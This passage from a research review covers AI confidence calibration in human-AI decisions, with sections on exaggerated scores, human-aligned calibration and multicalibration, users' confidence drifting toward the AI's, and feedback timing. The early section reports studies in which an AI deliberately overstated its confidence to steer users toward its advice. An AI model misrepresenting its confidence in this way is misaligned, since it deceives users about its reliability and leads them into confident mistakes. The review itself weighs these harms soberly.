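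The researchers then randomly gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated scores, with 50 people on each task. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated the painting and city tasks with 100 people in the UK, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

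In the city-photo experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), by contrast, an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one. The quality of the advice may explain the difference. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' second experiment, the advice was correct for 90% of the paintings, while people alone were correct for about 64%. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to people's, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements. In the city-photo experiments, the AI was only slightly more accurate than people alone, so it would be right in only about half of disagreements. Getting people to follow the advice more often would therefore help a lot with the paintings but hardly at all with the city photos.

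Nobody seems to have tested whether the gain lasts once users can learn to discount the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's reactions stayed the same throughout the study. With feedback, people removed about 80% of the bias in *Learning to Trust* and about 45% in the experiment by Zonca and colleagues, where they also had their own answers. If users discounted deliberate exaggeration to the same extent, about 20% to 55% of its effect would remain. The remaining effect could still be useful, because Zonca and colleagues' participants kept giving a more accurate adviser too little weight even with feedback.

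The exaggeration could also do lasting harm. The advice on sarcasm and income was wrong 22% of the time, so about one in five answers would be a confident-looking mistake. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, five confident mistakes were enough to lower people's bets for the rest of the session.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should judge an AI over a whole sequence of interactions, because a response that people prefer now may make them rely on the AI too much later. Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method can mislead users and isn't ready for practical use.

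### When a calibrated score clashes with the user's judgement

A calibrated AI can also lead people to poorer decisions when they have opinions of their own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider people whose inclination to act never falls as they or the AI become more confident. They prove that in infinitely many situations, no such person can make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated AI.

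For example, suppose someone checks 200 messages for scams. They feel either relaxed or suspicious about each message, and then the AI gives a 40% or 60% chance that it is a scam. The table shows how many messages really are scams.

| | AI states 40% | AI states 60% | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User relaxed | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| User suspicious | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 55 of 100 |
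| All messages | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

Suppose an AI that estimates whether messages are scams is perfectly calibrated, and the user's suspicion is a useful sign too. But of the messages that the user finds suspicious and the AI rates 60% likely to be scams, only 40% are scams. Perhaps many of these messages are genuine fraud warnings from banks, which look like scams to both the user and the AI.

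The best policy is to block a message if the user is suspicious or the AI states 60%, but not both. This is right for 150 messages, or 75%. Someone whose trust always rises with confidence can't follow this policy. The best they can do is block every message that either the user or the AI flags as suspicious, which is right for 140 messages, or 70%.

To do better, the user would have to learn that a higher AI score means a scam is less likely whenever they are already suspicious. They would have to read the score in reverse for half the messages, which many participants in *Learning to Trust* failed to learn. Platt scaling can't help because the AI's score is already calibrated.

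Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's alignment condition rules out this kind of conflict. Let $h$ be the user's confidence in an outcome, $a$ the AI's confidence in it, and $Y=1$ mean that it happens. Perfect alignment requires

$$P(Y=1 \mid h,a) \le P(Y=1 \mid h',a') \quad \text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } a\le a'$$

If both the user and the AI are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the outcome must be at least as common in the first group.

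Designers can achieve this through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the AI would show 10% or 80% when the user was relaxed, and 70% or 40% when they were suspicious. The user could then block every message above 50% and be right 75% of the time. Multicalibration requires the system to collect the user's opinion before showing its score, and the developer needs checked cases that include those opinions.

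Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also analysed data from the four tasks used by Vodrahalli and colleagues. People with advice outperformed the AI's scores on only one task, the city photos, where the scores came closest to alignment. But the four tasks differ in many ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a later experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with participants' own confidence by biasing which cards participants saw.

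When people's first guess was the worse bet, those in the well-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 points more often than those in the poorly aligned group, but the groups had seen different cards, which may explain some of the gap. A fourth group saw the same selection of cards as the poorly aligned group, with realigned AI scores, and made the better guess only about two points more often. The realignment reduced the worst violation of the condition only from 20 points to 12, so a more complete realignment might help more.

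Alignment may also make it easier for users to adapt. In the card game, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) divided people's confidence into four levels, and the AI's confidence had 13. A learner may have to work out the best decision for each of the 52 combinations without alignment, but needs only four thresholds for the AI's confidence with it, one for each level of their own.

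The researchers measure learning by regret, the total loss compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With $H$ levels of human confidence and $B$ levels of AI confidence, the worst-case regret over $T$ decisions grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{HBT}$. Under perfect alignment, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, however many levels the AI uses. On data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that learned thresholds did better than one that learned each combination of confidence levels separately, except on the census task. Nobody has yet shown how much faster people would learn with alignment.

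### The AI's confidence can change the user's own

Working with an AI may also change how confident people are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 more alone. They rated their confidence in each of their own answers, and in the middle stage they did so before seeing the AI's answer. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, while people were right about 64% of the time without its help.

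The researchers measured how far each person's average confidence was from the AI's. The table shows how many standard deviations this gap shrank by, compared with the first stage.

| | While working with the AI | After the AI had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback after each question | 0.32 | 0.18 |

People's confidence moved towards the AI's, and part of that shift remained after the AI was gone. With feedback, the shift was smaller, and the part that remained wasn't statistically significant. The shift was probably small overall. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, the standard deviation in the middle stage was about five points, so a change of 0.42 standard deviations would be about two points.

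No comparison group answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice may explain part of the change. Li and colleagues point out that some people's confidence fell towards the AI's while others' rose, which is evidence against a general boost in confidence. But people whose confidence starts unusually high or low often move back towards the average anyway.

Accuracy didn't improve, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy across participants fell from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. In the second stage, about three quarters of participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's made them more overconfident.

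This happened with an AI that was close to calibrated. An overconfident one might raise people's confidence in their own answers even more, even if they had learned to discount its scores. The experiment didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason not to leave scores too high. The effect could also cause problems for multicalibration, because a correction based on the user's own confidence may no longer be accurate after that confidence changes.

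### Quick outcomes, late outcomes and none

When outcomes arrive quickly, users can adapt, but the bias can still cause extra mistakes while they learn. In the first ten trials of *Learning to Trust*, people with the overconfident AI scored seven points lower than those with the standard one, or about 0.7 extra mistakes per person. The difference may partly be chance. If it is real, a million new users would make about 700,000 extra mistakes in their first ten answers. Relying on users makes more sense for biases that the developer can't measure, such as one that appears only in a particular user's work.

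Designers should correct the score before release, because users who have learned to adjust for a bias may keep adjusting after it is gone. Designers who correct the score later should tell users what the new numbers mean.

Feedback can also be quick but incomplete. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so neither the staff nor a developer who fits a correction to the lender's records can learn from those cases. By contrast, in an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, doctors start antibiotics before laboratory results arrive but later learn what the infection was, whatever they chose.

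Designers have a clear advantage over users when outcomes arrive late. A hospital, for example, can run the AI on last year's patients and fit a correction to their known outcomes, while its doctors would have to wait for new patients' outcomes. The case for correcting the score is strongest here, because people without feedback mostly take the score at face value.

If users never find out whether the AI was right and no checked cases resemble theirs, neither approach is reliable. The designer can then restrict what the AI does. Shen used the 200 checked questions to look for a confidence threshold above which a model could answer without human review. The threshold had to give 95% assurance that the model's error rate would stay below a limit. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold when the limit was 20%, and none did when it was 10%.

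The assurance also disappears when the questions change. Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to the misconceptions, and all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 points. A designer who can't check the scores on the questions users actually ask may do less harm by showing no number.
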